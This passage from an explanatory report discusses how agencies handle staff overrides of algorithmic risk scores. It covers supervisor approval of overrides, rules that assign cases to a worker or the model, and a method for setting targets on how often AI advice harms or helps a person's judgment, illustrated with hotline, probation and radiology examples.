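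The field evidence suggests that supervisors are not very selective about which overrides they approve. Federal probation officers in the United States needed approval for every override, and their overrides still made predictions worse. Requiring approval may also discourage good overrides, as it may have done with the mistaken flags in Allegheny County. In Catalonia's prisons, which use the RisCanvi tool, a second person has to validate any change to the computed risk level. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that staff there disagree with the algorithm in only 3.2% of cases. None of these agencies compared decisions with and without the approval rule, so we can only infer its effect.

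Reserving discretion for people who use it well would be more efficient, but they are hard to identify reliably, as the study of bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city found. If 60% of a worker's overrides are right, an agency needs at least 100 overrides with known outcomes to have a reasonable chance of showing that she does better than a coin flip. Someone who overrides one recommendation in ten needs 1,000 cases to produce 100 overrides, and the agency will never learn some of the outcomes because of selective labels.

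Experience and seniority are poor substitutes for such records. The model's predictions improved the readings of 48% of the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Neither experience nor accuracy without the model reliably predicted who would benefit. The researchers cite a 2026 reanalysis by Daniel Martin, which found larger gains among radiologists who had a more realistic idea of their own accuracy. An agency could test its staff for this cheaply by asking how confident they are in each of several past cases and checking their answers. It is an open question whether the test would identify the people who are right when they override a risk score.

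### Assigning each case to the person or the model

All the remedies so far rely on the person to recognise when to depart from the score. A rule can make that choice instead. Computer scientists call this learning to defer, a term from 2018 work by Madras and colleagues. The system estimates how often the model and the person each make mistakes on each type of case. The person decides a case when her expected error on that type is lower than the model's, and otherwise the model decides.

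A hypothetical hotline receives 1,000 reports, 700 about families with a long record and 300 about families with hardly any. The model is wrong in 10% of the long-record cases and in 40% of the others, because it has little data on those families. Workers are wrong in 20% of the long-record cases and 25% of the others.

| Who decides | Errors, long record (700) | Errors, little record (300) | Total errors |
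|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides every case | 70 | 120 | 190 |
| Workers decide every case | 140 | 75 | 215 |
| Model takes long records, workers the rest | 70 | 75 | 145 |
| Same rule, but a fault affects 150 long records | 145 | 75 | 220 |
| Same rule, but workers are wrong about 45% of little-known families | 70 | 135 | 205 |

Using the rule leads to fewer mistakes than relying on only the model or only the workers, because it uses each for the cases where they do better and didn't require any worker to notice that a score was wrong.

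In the fourth row, a database fault causes the model to give wrong answers for 60% of 150 families with long records, without lowering its confidence. The rule still assigns those families to the model because the estimated error for that type is still 10%. The total rises to 220, slightly more than if workers had decided everything from the original files. The workers who might have noticed the fault also no longer review these cases. An agency can reduce this danger by also sending workers a random sample of the model's cases and comparing the answers.

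In the last row, the agency believed its staff were wrong about a quarter of the families with little record, but the true figure is 45%, so the rule does worse than the model alone. Selective labels make this mistake easy to make. Staff may also become less accurate when the rule leaves them only the difficult cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a way to choose cases for staff without relying on outcomes. In their 2021 hotline study, they train a model to predict the workers' decisions and find the cases it predicts confidently. They then check that each prediction draws on the past decisions of many workers, not just one or two. If it does, the workers probably agree about such cases, and the system can defer to them. This avoids the problem of selective labels, but it assumes that workers who agree are right.

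The radiology data suggest how much a good rule could achieve. Agarwal and colleagues' rule assigned each case to the model alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the model's prediction. For cloudy areas in the lung, and assuming a missed diagnosis is very costly, the best rule sent about half of the cases to a radiologist, mostly without the model's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read everything, it reduced mistakes and saved about half of the cost of their time. If the radiologists had combined their own reading with the model's prediction perfectly, the rule would have shown them the prediction in nearly four fifths of cases, even with a missed diagnosis costing $10,000. These are calculations from the experiment's data, and radiologists who knew how the rule chose their cases might read those cases differently.

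Public agencies often can't let a model decide alone. Vicente and Matute note that European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, particularly those that affect them significantly. But an agency can still set a rule that hides the score in the types of case where staff do better without it.

### Setting targets for harm and for recovery

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, propose controlling the AI's advice directly. The person first lists the answers she considers plausible, and the AI replies with its own list. The AI does harm if it leaves out a right answer that was on her list, and it fails to help her recover if it leaves out a right answer that she also missed. The user sets a target for how often each may happen, as a share of all cases.

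The AI's list contains every answer that the model considers likely enough. There is one threshold for answers the person has listed and another for answers she has left out, and the system adjusts both after each case. Suppose the target for harm is 5% and the step size is 0.1. Each time the AI drops a right answer from the person's list, the threshold loosens by 0.095, so that future lists keep more of her answers. After every other case it tightens by 0.005. Nineteen cases without harm therefore offset one with it, which keeps the rate near one in 20. Noorani and colleagues prove that after *T* cases the harm rate is at most

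target + (1 + step size) / (step size × *T*).

With these numbers, the limit is 16% after 100 cases and 6.1% after 1,000. A similar limit applies to failures of recovery. The proof requires no assumptions about how people behave or how good the model is.

The researchers tested the method on 50 people who played 1,000 rounds of a counting game. Players saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed the number of certain shapes as a range of three whole numbers. They then saw the AI's list, looked briefly at the picture again and revised their guess. In the version with a 5% target for harm, players whose range contained the right number abandoned it 5% of the time when the AI did no harm and 35% of the time when it did. In another version, players who had missed the right number found it 36% of the time if it was on the AI's list and 6% of the time if it wasn't.

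These differences may arise partly because the AI failed on harder pictures. But the researchers also assigned players to versions at random, and a looser target for harm led players to abandon more right answers, while a stricter target for recovery led them to recover from more mistakes. This is the only remedy here that lets an agency choose how much of one kind of mistake to accept to avoid the other.

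Applying it to risk scores would be difficult. The system has to learn the right answer after every case, whereas a probation service waits two years to see whether a client reoffends. A choice between investigating a report and closing it also has only two answers. A list of both always includes the right one and can never do harm, but it doesn't help the worker choose. A probation service could use a scale with more options, such as four risk bands, but then nobody would find out which band was right for a particular client.
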